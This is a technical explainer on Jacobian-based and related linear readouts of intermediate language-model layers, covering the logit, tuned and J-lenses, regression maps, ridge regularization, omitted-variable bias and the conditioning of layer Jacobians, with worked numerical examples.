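# Regularizing Jacobian-based readouts of intermediate layers in language models

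## What does a linear readout of an intermediate layer compute?

A Jacobian-based readout decodes the internal state of a language model into words. The model turns text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and passes them through dozens of layers before it produces the next word. The readout takes a vector from an intermediate layer, multiplies it by a fixed matrix that approximates all the remaining layers, and returns a ranked list of words. Researchers estimate this matrix from samples of text, so it contains error. The standard way to stabilize an unstable estimate is regularization, which adds a penalty or constraint to keep the estimate from fitting noise in the data. Whether regularization suits these matrices depends on what they compute.

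### From text to scores

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps one vector, the residual stream, usually several thousand numbers long. Each layer computes an update and adds it to this vector. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write this as h_next = h + F(h). Some of the update comes from attention, which moves information between positions, and some from blocks that work within a single position. From here on, h is the activation at the intermediate layer under study and y is the state at the final layer.

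The final normalization and the unembedding matrix W_U turn y into a prediction. The normalization rescales the vector to a standard size and weights each coordinate by a learned gain. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives a common version as Γz / r(z) for an input vector z, where r(z) is the root-mean-square size of the entries of z and Γ holds the gains. W_U has one row per vocabulary token, so multiplying the normalized vector by W_U gives one score, or logit, for each token. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities without changing their order.

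Doubling the length of z also doubles r(z), and the two cancel in the normalization, so the ranked list of words depends only on the vector's direction. A penalty that shrinks the map can therefore change the list only if it shrinks the map unevenly, rather than by one common factor.

### Why the middle of the network does not read as words

The residual stream has the same length at every layer, so nothing prevents a researcher from taking h out of the middle and sending it straight through the final normalization and the unembedding. This is the logit lens, which dates from 2020:

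softmax(W_U norm(h))

The readout treats every later layer's update as zero. This is a fair approximation near the end of the network, where little remains to be added, but it often fails in earlier layers. Belrose and colleagues could not get interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction in more than half of the layers was often just the input token.

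Belrose and colleagues give two reasons why the logit lens can fail. First, the updates from later layers do not average out to zero, so dropping them also removes a constant offset on which the unembedding may rely. Second, the representation changes from layer to layer. In Pythia 12B, they found that the statistics of hidden states grew less alike as the distance between layers increased, and that a couple of coordinates with enormous variance appeared abruptly at layer 4. The direction that represents "Mars" a third of the way through the network may therefore differ from the one that W_U scores as "Mars" at the end. In an extreme case, a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and undo the rotations at the end. Its output would be unchanged, but the logit lens would return gibberish at the intermediate layers.

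What the logit lens lacks is a translation from the coordinates of the middle layer to those of the last one.

### Two ways to get a translation

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns it. Each layer gets a square matrix A and an offset vector b, and the readout becomes

softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

Training adjusts A and b to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between the readout's probabilities and the model's own final probabilities. The model stays frozen. Belrose and colleagues started every map at the identity, trained for 250 steps, and applied a small weight decay, which penalizes large trained weights. This family of readouts has therefore used mild regularization from early on, but as a training setting rather than an object of study.

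The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes its translation from calculus. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published it in July 2026 at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Its entry in row i and column j records how far output coordinate i moves, per unit, when something nudges input coordinate j very slightly. The lens uses an average of such tables:

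J = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_layer,t ]

Here t is the position of the nudge and t′ the position of the effect. The average runs over all t, over every t′ at or after t (a transformer of this type cannot influence earlier positions), and over a thousand sequences of 128 tokens from text resembling the pretraining data. The readout is

softmax(W_U norm(J h))

If J is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. The blog post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* tests this in new code and reports a difference of zero between the two.

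*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the J-lens using a first-order expansion, which approximates the output near a reference activation as the output at that reference plus J times the difference between the two activations. The J-lens instead multiplies J by the whole activation and drops the reference term, so it has no counterpart to the tuned lens's b. The resulting list describes what the activation tends to push the model towards saying, now or later, and does not attempt to reconstruct y. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, similarly says that the two older lenses mainly estimate which token comes next, while the J-lens characterizes influence on the output.

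### How to compute J

The software that trains neural networks can compute these slopes automatically. It runs the model backwards and returns the slope of any one output number with respect to every internal activation. Gurnee and colleagues use it as follows.

1. Run the model forward on one prompt and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Pick one coordinate i of the target layer. Sum that coordinate over all positions, and run one backward pass from the sum.
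3. The pass returns, for each source position t, the total slope of that coordinate at t and all later positions. Average over t. The result is row i of the prompt's Jacobian.
4. Repeat for every coordinate, then average the finished matrices over prompts, entry by entry.

A single backward pass covers all the layers, but the method needs one pass per output dimension. With several thousand dimensions and a thousand prompts, that makes millions of passes. They run in batches and are needed only once per model.

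The recipe sums over target positions, whereas the definition averages over them. If the definition weights all pairs of positions equally, the sum is 64.5 times larger for sequences of 128 tokens, but the normalization removes this constant factor. The choice of target layer matters more. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they used for most of their results, Gurnee and colleagues take slopes at the second-to-last layer because including the last block sometimes added noisy artifacts to the lists.

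The derivatives can be computed very accurately. The GPT-2 replication compared them with the measured effects of small nudges to the network and found a largest relative error of 8.4 × 10⁻⁷. However, accurate derivatives do not guarantee a useful average, and the replication's result for the lens was negative.

Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over many prompts. A single prompt's Jacobian is exact for that prompt, but it mixes a direction's general tendency to make the model say a word with how the model uses the direction in that particular context. For example, a nudge along a direction that carries "Mars" may raise the score of "red" in a question about planets and the score of "war" in a passage on Roman religion. These local effects differ between prompts, so averaging over a thousand unrelated prompts should largely cancel them and leave the effects that the nudge has in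 every context. Those presumably include making "Mars" itself more likely.

The cancellation can also remove information that matters on every prompt. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, warn that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. As an invented example, suppose each activation has two numbers. On one prompt, the later layers pass both numbers through unchanged. On another, they pass the first through unchanged and flip the sign of the second. Both numbers affect the output at full strength on both prompts, but the average of the two Jacobians keeps the first number and erases the second.

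### One question, three readouts

Gurnee and colleagues compare the lenses on a prompt whose answer is the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. To answer "red", Sonnet 4.5 first has to derive "Mars". "Mars" is an intermediate concept, meaning a word that the model needs to reach the answer but that appears in neither the question nor the answer. They number the layers from 0 to 100 by percentage of the network's depth.

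The J-lens's top entry is "color" in the early part of the usable range, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gives "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 its top entries are fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens ranks "red" first from layer 38 onward. "Mars" appears further down its list in some layers, behind words that predict the output.

The tuned lens's answer fits its training, which rewards agreement with the final output. That output is "red", and a linear map can already guess it by layer 38. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, a public review that Anthropic invited, explains the difference using regression in place of the tuned lens's training. Regression predicts what the final layer will probably contain when the model is in this sort of state, so it includes everything that later layers usually derive from that state. A slope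 measures only the effect of an infinitesimal change, which is too small to trigger those derivations.

The six prompts in that comparison, including the Mars one, were chosen to show the weaknesses of the older lenses, so they illustrate how those lenses fail but don't measure how often. A similar pattern appears in a small open model. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer for newcomers, applies the J-lens and the logit lens to Google's 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" appears in the J-lens list at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to 24, while "spider" becomes visible with the logit lens only after layer 26. This is one prompt on one model, and the answers to both this prompt and the Mars one were known in advance, which makes a plausible list easy to recognize.

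A readout can be faithful in different senses. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens does well at matching the model's output, while the J-lens does well at recovering the intermediate concept. A stricter, causal test is to change the activation along the direction the lens supplies and check whether the answer changes accordingly. On a prompt about how many legs the web-spinning animal has, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the J-lens directions for "spider" and "ant" inside Sonnet 4.5, and its answer changed from 8 to 6.

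### Strong directions, weak directions

Any matrix, including J, has a singular value decomposition, which consists of perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, …, matching perpendicular output directions u₁, u₂, …, and numbers σ₁, σ₂, … called singular values. The matrix multiplies the component of h along each vᵢ by σᵢ and outputs the result along uᵢ. Ostrow and colleagues use this decomposition to analyze the direction that the J-lens assigns to a token in the middle layer. If w is the token's row of the unembedding, and the gains Γ are left out, that direction is the sum of σᵢ⟨uᵢ, w⟩vᵢ over all i. Each vᵢ is weighted by its singular value and by how well uᵢ lines up with w. When σᵢ is tiny, vᵢ contributes almost nothing to the readout, whatever information h holds along it.

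The condition number of a matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. When the condition number is large, multiplying by the matrix scales some directions far more than others. This becomes a concern when the matrix has to be inverted, because inversion replaces each singular value σ with 1/σ, so the weakest direction becomes the strongest.

The regression map W is the matrix that, with a suitable offset, predicts y from h with the smallest mean squared error. Yan and colleagues give the textbook solution, W = CΣ⁻¹, which uses the inverse of Σ, the covariance matrix of h. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each coordinate of h, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. C is the covariance of y with h.

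A toy example with two coordinates shows what the inverse can do. Let each coordinate have variance 1 and let their covariance be 0.98, so that they nearly always move together:

Σ = ( 1, 0.98 ; 0.98, 1 )

Its singular values are 1.98, along the direction (1, 1) where the coordinates agree, and 0.02, along (1, −1) where they differ, so its condition number is 99. Suppose one coordinate of y has true covariance C = (0.99, 0.99) with the pair. The formula gives W = (0.5, 0.5), which weights the two coordinates equally. If a finite sample instead yields C = (1.00, 0.98), an error of about one percent in each entry, the formula gives W = (1, 0), which puts all the weight on the first coordinate.

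No one would notice the difference between the two versions of W on ordinary activations. For example, both predict 1 for h = (1, 1). But for h = (1, −1), which almost never occurs in the sample, the correct map predicts 0 and the other predicts 1. Two readouts can therefore agree on nearly all text but differ on an unusual activation, which may well be the one an investigator wants to decode.

Computing J, unlike computing W, requires no inverse. Yan and colleagues show that the average Jacobian equals W exactly if activations follow a Gaussian distribution and the network is smooth enough. Ostrow and colleagues point out that real activations are not Gaussian, because they have heavy tails and a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They also prove that the singular values of J do not determine how much of the variance of h lies along the corresponding directions, so h can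 vary little along a direction with a large singular value, or a lot along one with a small singular value.

J and W are both estimated from a finite amount of text, and each has weak directions in which errors can go unnoticed. According to the invited review, the averaging behind J is crude and will probably miss some concepts and indicate others that are not there. When can a reader trust the words such a map produces, and does a penalty on the map make them more trustworthy?

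## Where does an inverse problem arise in these readouts?

Mathematicians developed ridge penalties and truncation for inverse problems, which involve recovering a cause from its effect, such as a sharp scene from a blurred photograph. Undoing the blur amplifies noise in the picture, and a penalty limits that amplification. A readout that doesn't invert anything doesn't need this remedy, though it may need a different one. We therefore need to establish which operations around the J-lens and the regression map involve an inversion.

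### Why inversion magnifies noise

The problem is to find x from d = Mx + n, where M is a known matrix (the blur), x is the unknown (the scene), d is the data and n is noise. By Jacques Hadamard's definition, a problem is well-posed if a solution exists, the solution is unique, and a small change in the data changes the solution only slightly. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed.

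The singular value decomposition shows how inversion can fail. M multiplies xᵢ, the component of x along each direction vᵢ, by σᵢ. Noise can push d outside the range of M, in which case no exact solution exists and one has to use the closest fit. If σᵢ is zero, d contains no information about xᵢ, so every value of xᵢ fits equally well and the solution is not unique. If σᵢ is small but not zero, dividing the matching part of d by σᵢ also divides its noise nᵢ, so the result is xᵢ + nᵢ/σᵢ. With noise of 0.01 in every direction, the error is 0.001 where σᵢ is 10, and 10 where σᵢ is 0.001.

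A square matrix with tiny but nonzero singular values technically passes all three tests, because its inverse exists and is continuous. Neumaier argues in *Solving Ill-Conditioned and Singular Linear Systems* that this matters little in practice, because an ill-conditioned system behaves numerically like a singular one, and its plain inverse usually gives a meaningless answer.

Regularization multiplies each recovered component by a filter factor φᵢ between 0 and 1. Truncated SVD uses 1 for the largest singular values and 0 for the rest. Ridge minimizes ‖d − Mx‖² + λ‖x‖², which splits into a separate small problem for each component: minimize (dᵢ − σᵢxᵢ)² + λxᵢ². Setting the derivative to zero gives

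xᵢ = σᵢdᵢ / (σᵢ² + λ) = φᵢ · (dᵢ/σᵢ), with φᵢ = σᵢ² / (σᵢ² + λ)

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, derive the same result in matrix form. Tan and Fox, in *Regularization Methods for Linear Inverse Problems*, write the penalty weight as λ², so values of λ from different authors are not always comparable. With the weight written as λ, as it is here, a component with σᵢ² = λ keeps half its size, one with σᵢ² = 100λ keeps 99 percent, and one with σᵢ² = λ/100 keeps 1 percent. The noise now contributes σᵢnᵢ/(σᵢ² + λ), which never exceeds nᵢ/(2√λ) however small σᵢ becomes.

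The filter removes signal along with noise. Tan and Fox give the general form for a penalty that pulls towards a default solution, called the shrinkage target. Each component of the estimate is φᵢ times the value estimated from the data plus (1 − φᵢ) times the target, and where σᵢ is zero the answer is the target alone. Regularization therefore replaces a component that the data have lost with an assumption rather than recovering it, and the accuracy of the result depends on that assumption. For photographs, it is fairly safe to assume that neighboring pixels resemble each other. For a map between two layers of a language model, the usual candidates for the target are zero and the identity, and neither is obviously right.

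### Reading with J runs forwards

Applying J to an activation h requires no inversion, and the product Jh always exists and is unique. An error δ in the activation changes the product by Jδ, whose length is at most σ₁ times that of δ, and an error E in the matrix changes it by Eh. Neither expression involves dividing by a small number, so even a condition number of a million would not by itself make the forward readout unstable.

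Strong directions can distort the readout more than weak ones. The ranking depends only on the direction of Jh, so a few large singular values can determine it. Suppose h has a component of 1 along a direction with gain 10, and a component of 3 along a direction with gain 1. The first component accounts for 10 percent of the squared length of h but 92 percent of the squared length of Jh.

GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) seems to have this problem. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a blog post, reports that the dominant directions of J in this model have about ten times the gain of the residual pathway, the route by which an activation passes unchanged through the later layers. These directions favored grammar and punctuation over content, and the unmodified J-lens matched the model's next token less well than the logit lens did. The evidence comes from one small model and one metric, with some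 samples as small as 32.

Ostrow and colleagues show that the gain of J along any direction is the product of three factors: the average size of a nudge's effect, how steady that effect is across later positions, and how consistent it is across contexts. A large singular value can therefore mean that a direction's effect is reliable, which is what averaging is supposed to pick out, or only that the effect is large. Truncated SVD doesn't distinguish these cases, because it keeps the strongest directions at full strength.

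### Fitting, decomposing and editing run backwards

The regression map is another matter, because W = CΣ⁻¹ contains an explicit inverse. Its weak directions are those along which activations hardly vary. Let τᵢ² be the variance of h along the i-th singular direction of Σ. Ridge regression replaces W with

W_λ = C(Σ + λI)⁻¹

and its filter factors are τᵢ²/(τᵢ² + λ), the same formula with τ in place of σ.

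In the earlier example, two coordinates nearly always move together, with variance 1.98 where they agree and 0.02 where they differ, and a small error in C turned the correct map (0.5, 0.5) into (1, 0). A ridge penalty with λ = 0.02 has filter factors of 0.99 and 0.5 and gives roughly (0.75, 0.25). With λ = 0.2, the factors are 0.91 and 0.09, and the map becomes (0.50, 0.41). Truncating the weak direction recovers the correct map exactly, but only because that map has no component along the discarded direction. If the correct map had been (1, 0), truncation would still have given (0.5, 0.5).

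If a researcher has fewer samples than coordinates, some singular values of Σ are exactly zero, so Σ⁻¹ does not exist and infinitely many maps fit the sample equally well. The tuned lens has the same weakness, even though it learns its map by gradual training and never computes Σ⁻¹, because its training text provides just as little information about directions in which activations hardly vary.

Decomposing an activation is a second inverse problem. Gurnee and colleagues list the concepts in h by writing it as a weighted sum of J-lens vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the weights are not unique. They narrow the choice by requiring non-negative weights and typically allowing no more than 25 vectors. These constraints regularize the problem without a penalty term, and different constraints could produce a different list of concepts. Editing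 an activation also involves an inversion. To swap "spider" for "ant", they use the pseudoinverse of the matrix formed by the two lens vectors. The pseudoinverse is a substitute for the inverse that works on non-square matrices, and it becomes unstable when the two vectors are nearly parallel.

### When the average slope equals the regression slope

J and W have different weaknesses, and yet they coincide when activations are Gaussian. The proof by Yan and colleagues rests on Stein's lemma. For a single standard Gaussian variable Z, the lemma is

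E[Z f(Z)] = E[f′(Z)]

The left side is a covariance between input and output, and the right side is an average slope. With f(Z) = Z³, the left side is E[Z⁴] = 3 and the right side is E[3Z²] = 3.

For vectors, suppose y = f(h), where f is smooth and h has mean μ and probability density p. The derivation takes five steps.

1. Write one entry of the average Jacobian as an integral: Jᵢⱼ = ∫ (∂fᵢ/∂hⱼ) p(h) dh.
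2. Integrate by parts, which moves the derivative from f to p and changes the sign: Jᵢⱼ = −∫ fᵢ(h) (∂p/∂hⱼ) dh. This requires fᵢ(h)p(h) to vanish far from the mean, so f must not grow too fast.
3. Replace ∂p/∂hⱼ with p(h) · ∂log p/∂hⱼ, which is the same thing. The vector of these logarithmic slopes is the score, s(h). Collecting the entries gives J = −E[f(h) s(h)ᵀ].
4. Put in the Gaussian density. Its logarithm is a constant minus ½(h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ), so s(h) = −Σ⁻¹(h − μ).
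5. Substitute: J = E[f(h)(h − μ)ᵀ] Σ⁻¹ = CΣ⁻¹ = W.

The first three steps hold for any smooth density that is positive everywhere. Step 4 assumes the density is Gaussian, which introduces Σ⁻¹.

Even where the identity is exact, it equates the true maps, not their estimates. Backpropagation computes the slope along a direction at every activation in the sample, even if the activations vary little in that direction. Regression has to infer the same slope from that small variation and divide by its variance. A researcher who wants the average slope and has access to the model's gradients can therefore avoid the ill-posed problem by computing J directly. Averaging over prompts still leaves sampling error in J, but computing J requires no inverse that would magnify this error.

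### Real activations break the Gaussian step

When activations are not Gaussian, the score equals its Gaussian form plus a remainder r(h). Yan and colleagues carry the remainder through the derivation and obtain an exact gap:

W − J = E[(y − E[y]) r(h)ᵀ]

The gap between the two maps is zero if h is Gaussian or f is linear. Language models are nonlinear and have non-Gaussian activations, so the maps can differ, although Yan and colleagues find that the gap narrows towards the final layers of Qwen3-8B.

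To illustrate the gap between W and J, suppose a coordinate of h is 0 on 90 percent of tokens, +1 on 5 percent and −1 on 5 percent, and the later layers cube it. All the observed outputs lie on a straight line of slope 1, so W = 1 and the regression map predicts perfectly. But the slope of the cube is 0 at 0 and 3 at ±1, so J = 0.3. The values differ because W predicts the final state from the activation, while J is the average response to a very small change in the activation, and on most tokens that response is zero. Real activations are heavy-tailed, so they are closer to this example than to a bell curve.

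The proof also needs a density that fills the whole space, but activations may lie on a thin curved surface inside it, as *How to track your tangent space* (2026) supposes. The paper splits each Jacobian into a part along the surface and a part pointing off it. The off-surface slopes are real properties of the network, but natural activations never vary in those directions. Unless some direction runs along the surface almost everywhere, one could change J by any matrix without altering what the network does on the surface. W has the opposite limitation, since it depends only on activations that occur. It is therefore hard to say how much of J concerns the model's ordinary computation rather than states it never enters.

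### What the Jacobian holds fixed

A more consequential assumption, implied by the notation y = f(h), is that the final state depends on only one activation. Attention in the later layers also brings in information from other positions. If z stands for everything else in the context that reaches the final state, then y = f(h, z). Backpropagation gives the slope with respect to h with z held fixed. Regression uses only pairs of h and y, and in real text z varies along with h.

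The linear case shows the consequence. If y = Ph + Qz, then J = P. The regression map is

W = P + QR

where R is the map that best predicts z from h. Economists call the extra term QR omitted-variable bias: the regression credits h with effects that belong to its usual companions. This bias has nothing to do with the shape of the distribution and remains when every variable is Gaussian. Stein's lemma still holds if f(h) means the expected final state given h, but the slope of that function already includes the companions, so it is not the slope that backpropagation computes. Gurnee and colleagues concede both points, the non-Gaussian activations and the dependence on more than h, when they use the lemma to motivate their template lens.

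*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an extreme case. Two coordinates always hold the same value, and the output copies the second. Regressing the output on the first coordinate gives a slope of 1, although changing only that coordinate leaves the output unchanged.

Guo and colleagues also measured the effect in GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They used directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, each ideally standing for one concept. They regressed the log-probability of the correct answer on the activation's component along each direction, then computed the average slope along the same direction by backpropagation. The average slope was typically 3 to 5 percent as large as the regression coefficient. The omitted-variable term had a median size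 of 41 to 59 percent of the coefficient across models, and the mismatch between the coefficient and the average slope was larger still. When they pushed activations a small distance along a separate set of directions, the slopes predicted the result almost exactly, while the coefficients were more than a hundred times too large.

These figures probably overstate the problem for W. Each regression used a single number from the activation and omitted everything else, including the other coordinates at the same position, whereas W uses every coordinate of h and omits only what lies elsewhere in the context. The groups of prompts were also small, with at most eleven prompts each. The direction of the result is still hard to dismiss, since it recurs in all four models and agrees with direct interventions. J also has a limit, because it is a causal map for small changes and becomes less reliable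 as the changes grow. For pushes at five times a direction's largest observed activation, the slope was off by more than half the measured effect in most cases.

### Why regression-like lenses jump to the answer

Omitted variables are one possible reason the tuned lens gave "red" on the Mars prompt while the J-lens still gave "Mars". In ordinary text, an activation that carries "Mars" tends to occur near other mentions of the planet, some of which include its color. Later layers can retrieve "red" from those positions. A regression would attribute "red" to the activation, but a Jacobian would not, because it holds the other positions fixed.

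*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* offers the explanation that regression absorbs what later layers derive from "Mars" itself, which doesn't depend on other positions. This is the curvature that makes W differ from J in the cubing example above. The two explanations are compatible and could both apply to the same prompt.

Another, more mundane explanation is that the two readouts differ in target as well as method, since the tuned lens trains on the next token, whereas J averages over all later positions. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, and the tuned lens performed worst overall. It recovered almost nothing on the association and poetry prompts, where the next token is a period or a line break, so a next-token lens would reveal little. The review also reports that J-lenses restricted to the current position only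 mildly outperform the logit lens on these tests, which suggests that much of the J-lens's advantage comes from including later positions. Fitting a regression map to the same averaged future states as J would help separate the effect of the method from that of the target. The template lens provides some evidence that the method matters, since it is also built from covariances, targets whole words, and sometimes reads out the answer in early layers.

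The J-lens has a clearer advantage in the causal tests. On prompts that need several steps of reasoning, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept disturbed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. However, the tuned lens agrees best with the model's own next-token distribution at every depth, and the J-lens agrees less than even the logit lens through most of the network. High agreement can also come from something other than the activation. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from its offset b, which is the same for every input.

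### No penalty removes the bias

Could a well-chosen penalty turn W into something closer to J? It can reduce the part of the difference that comes from sampling error along weak directions. The omitted-variable term is not sampling error. It remains with unlimited text, and in the linear case one can see what ridge does to it. The covariance of y with h is C = (P + QR)Σ, so

W_λ = (P + QR) Σ(Σ + λI)⁻¹

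In each direction, the filter multiplies the direct effect P and the bias QR by the same factor. A stronger penalty therefore shrinks both, and no value of λ removes one while keeping the other. Truncation also applies the same factor to both, either 1 or 0.

Methods other than ridge can have the same difficulty. For example, suppose two networks each have a single-number activation h. In the first, another position holds a noisy copy of the activation, z = h + e, and the output is y = z. In the second, the output is y = h + e′, where e′ is independent noise from elsewhere in the context with the same distribution as e. The pairs (h, y) then have the same distribution in both networks. But nudging h leaves the output unchanged in the first network (J = 0) and changes it by the same amount as h in the second (J = 1). Any method that uses only the pairs must return the same map for both networks,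 whatever its penalty.

Guo and colleagues prove a related result for edits that move activations outside the observed range. Within a broad class of possible networks, no statistic computed from observed activations and outputs, including a penalized fit, can determine the size or even the sign of such an edit's effect.

A penalty may bring W nearer to J by chance. Heavy ridge shrinks the slope from 1 towards the correct value of 0 in the first of the two networks, but moves it away from the correct value in the second. Determining which case applies requires information from outside the regression, such as the gradients. Held-out prediction error doesn't provide it, because the variables correlated with h also predict the final state on new text, so a map that includes their effects will score better than one that leaves them out.

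## When are the maps ill-conditioned?

A penalty on W can limit sampling error, the amount of which depends on how unevenly the activations vary, a property of Σ. The singular values of J depend instead on how the later layers respond to a small change in their input. Either Σ or J can be ill-conditioned while the other is not.

### A few coordinates dominate Σ

Activations are anisotropic when they vary much more along some directions than others. In language models, a few coordinates cause much of this. William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel reported in 2021 that one to three "rogue dimensions" often dominate the cosine similarity between two activations in models such as BERT and GPT-2, but that other dimensions matter more to the model's behavior. In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues described the extreme cases, which they called massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*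 (2026) summarizes their finding that a few coordinates reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, mostly at a single token position, and hardly change from one input to another.

A value that never changes adds no variance by itself, so its effect on Σ depends on which positions a researcher pools with it. Suppose one coordinate equals 1,000 at the first position of every 128-token sequence and has mean 0 and variance 1 at all other positions. Every other coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 throughout, and no two coordinates are correlated. Over all positions, the first-mentioned coordinate has a variance of about (1/128)(127/128) × 1,000², or 7,750, and so the condition number of Σ is about the same. Without the first position, the condition number is 1. Ostrow and colleagues skip the first 16 tokens of each text when they fit a J-lens because the abnormal activations occur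 there.

Outliers can also appear later in a text. According to *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), one coordinate of Llama 3.1, number 788, holds 32 percent of the variance of the residual stream. In the 8B version, which has 4,096 coordinates, that would be about 1,900 times the average variance of the others. The condition number of Σ must then be at least 1,900, because the largest singular value of Σ is at least its largest diagonal entry, and the smallest singular value is at most its smallest diagonal entry. The outlier appears at positions that carry content. It is absent at the position where the model commits to a decision, but the activations there spread over only about 10 to 14 effective dimensions, so Σ is still far from a multiple of the identity.

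*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values that differ widely between models, from around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B to no more than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and a 7B OLMo model. In layers with very large values, one or two directions account for 50 to 90 percent of the variance. In models without such values, it takes hundreds of directions to account for that much.

Training seems to matter more than architecture. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that avoided the usual outliers after its developers replaced Adam, the standard training algorithm. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested an architectural remedy by giving models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for the answer, but the outlier reappeared inside that channel.

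A large condition number caused by one oversized coordinate adds little error to W, because the error depends on the small variances and the oversized coordinate doesn't make those smaller. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation lowers the condition number in this case. Rescaling doesn't help with the two nearly identical coordinates in the earlier example, where the variances were already 1 and the condition number was 99.

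Outliers affect which directions ridge shrinks most. With λ = 1, ridge keeps 99.9 percent of the component along a direction with variance 1,900, but only half of the component along a direction with variance 1. Ridge on raw activations therefore leaves the outlier direction almost unchanged and shrinks the others. If Timkey and van Schijndel's result carries over, those other directions include most of what the model uses.

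### Why depth spreads the singular values of J

Within one token position, the Jacobian of layer k is I + A_k. The identity comes from the residual path, and A_k is the slope of the layer's own update. The Jacobian from the middle of the network to the end is the product of these matrices:

(I + A_L) ⋯ (I + A_{ℓ+2})(I + A_{ℓ+1})

Suppose 20 layers act on the same directions, and each multiplies one direction by 1.1, another by 1 and a third by 0.9. A single layer's largest and smallest gains differ by a factor of 1.2. After 20 layers, the gains are 6.7, 1 and 0.12, so the largest and smallest differ by a factor of 55. Ostrow and colleagues describe this growth with finite-time Lyapunov exponents, a tool from the study of chaotic systems. The exponent of a direction is the logarithm of its singular value divided by the number of layers, so if two directions have different exponents, the ratio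 of their singular values grows exponentially with depth.

The residual path limits the spread of the singular values. If A_k has rank r, so that the update responds to only r independent directions, then at least d − 2r of the d singular values of I + A_k equal exactly 1. For the product of 16 such layers, the bound is d − 32r. With 4,096 dimensions and updates of rank 50, at least 2,496 singular values of the product would still equal 1.

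Even so, an identity term doesn't guarantee a good condition number. Consider a layer that passes two coordinates through unchanged and also adds ten times the second to the first:

I + A = ( 1, 10 ; 0, 1 )

Both eigenvalues are 1, but the singular values are 10.1 and 0.099, so the condition number is 102. The layer turns most changes in the input into changes in the first coordinate, without weakening either coordinate.

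How far trained networks behave like this has to be measured. Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* that networks built as products of layers tend towards a few large singular values and many small ones, whatever the training data. Their results are for simplified networks, such as one with 10 layers of width 64, not transformers.

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the Jacobian of every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. In Llama, the typical condition number of a single layer was about 10⁶ in layers 0 to 4, between 10² and 10³ in layers 5 to 19, and between 10⁵ and 10⁶ from layer 20 on. This pattern came from the smallest singular value, which fell sharply at both ends of the network, while the largest stayed fairly steady through the middle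 and late layers.

The highest of these figures may be unreliable because the Jacobians are computed in 32-bit arithmetic, which carries about seven significant digits. At a ratio of 10⁶, the smallest singular value may be partly rounding error.

In the same measurements on Llama, the ratio of the Frobenius norm of the layer's own slope matrix A_k to that of the full Jacobian fell from 0.96 to 0.52 with depth. The residual path therefore matters more in later layers. Treating a layer as the identity plus a small correction is a poor approximation early in the network but a better one later.

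Fernando and Guitchounts then multiplied the layers together and computed the effective rank of the product, a count of directions that gives more weight to the stronger ones. It was 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers, out of 4,096 dimensions. Gemma's full product had an effective rank of 5.9. In OLMo it was about 326 before training and 42 after, so training accounts for most of the collapse.

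Much of the ill-conditioning comes from the mechanism in the two-coordinate example. Removing the part of each layer's Jacobian that stretches the input without changing the eigenvalues raised the effective rank of the product of Llama's layer Jacobians from 7.1 to 45.4.

These products differ from the J-lens matrix because Fernando and Guitchounts gave each layer a single token at a time, which removes all influence between positions. They also kept at most 512 singular values when multiplying, so the 436 for Llama's last layer and the 326 for untrained OLMo are probably too low, and the true collapse may be larger than measured.

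### What averaging does to the spectrum

Averaging over prompts can make the conditioning worse or better. In the earlier example where one prompt's Jacobian flips a sign, both Jacobians have a condition number of 1, but their average has a singular value of zero.

Averaging can also produce a map that is better conditioned than the individual Jacobians. Suppose the Jacobian multiplies two coordinates by 4 and 0.1 on one prompt, and by 0.1 and 4 on another. Each Jacobian has a condition number of 40, but their average multiplies both coordinates by 2.05, so its condition number is 1. More generally, Ostrow and colleagues prove that if every prompt's Jacobian has the same steeply falling singular values but assigns them at random to a fixed set of directions, the average tends to a completely flat spectrum.

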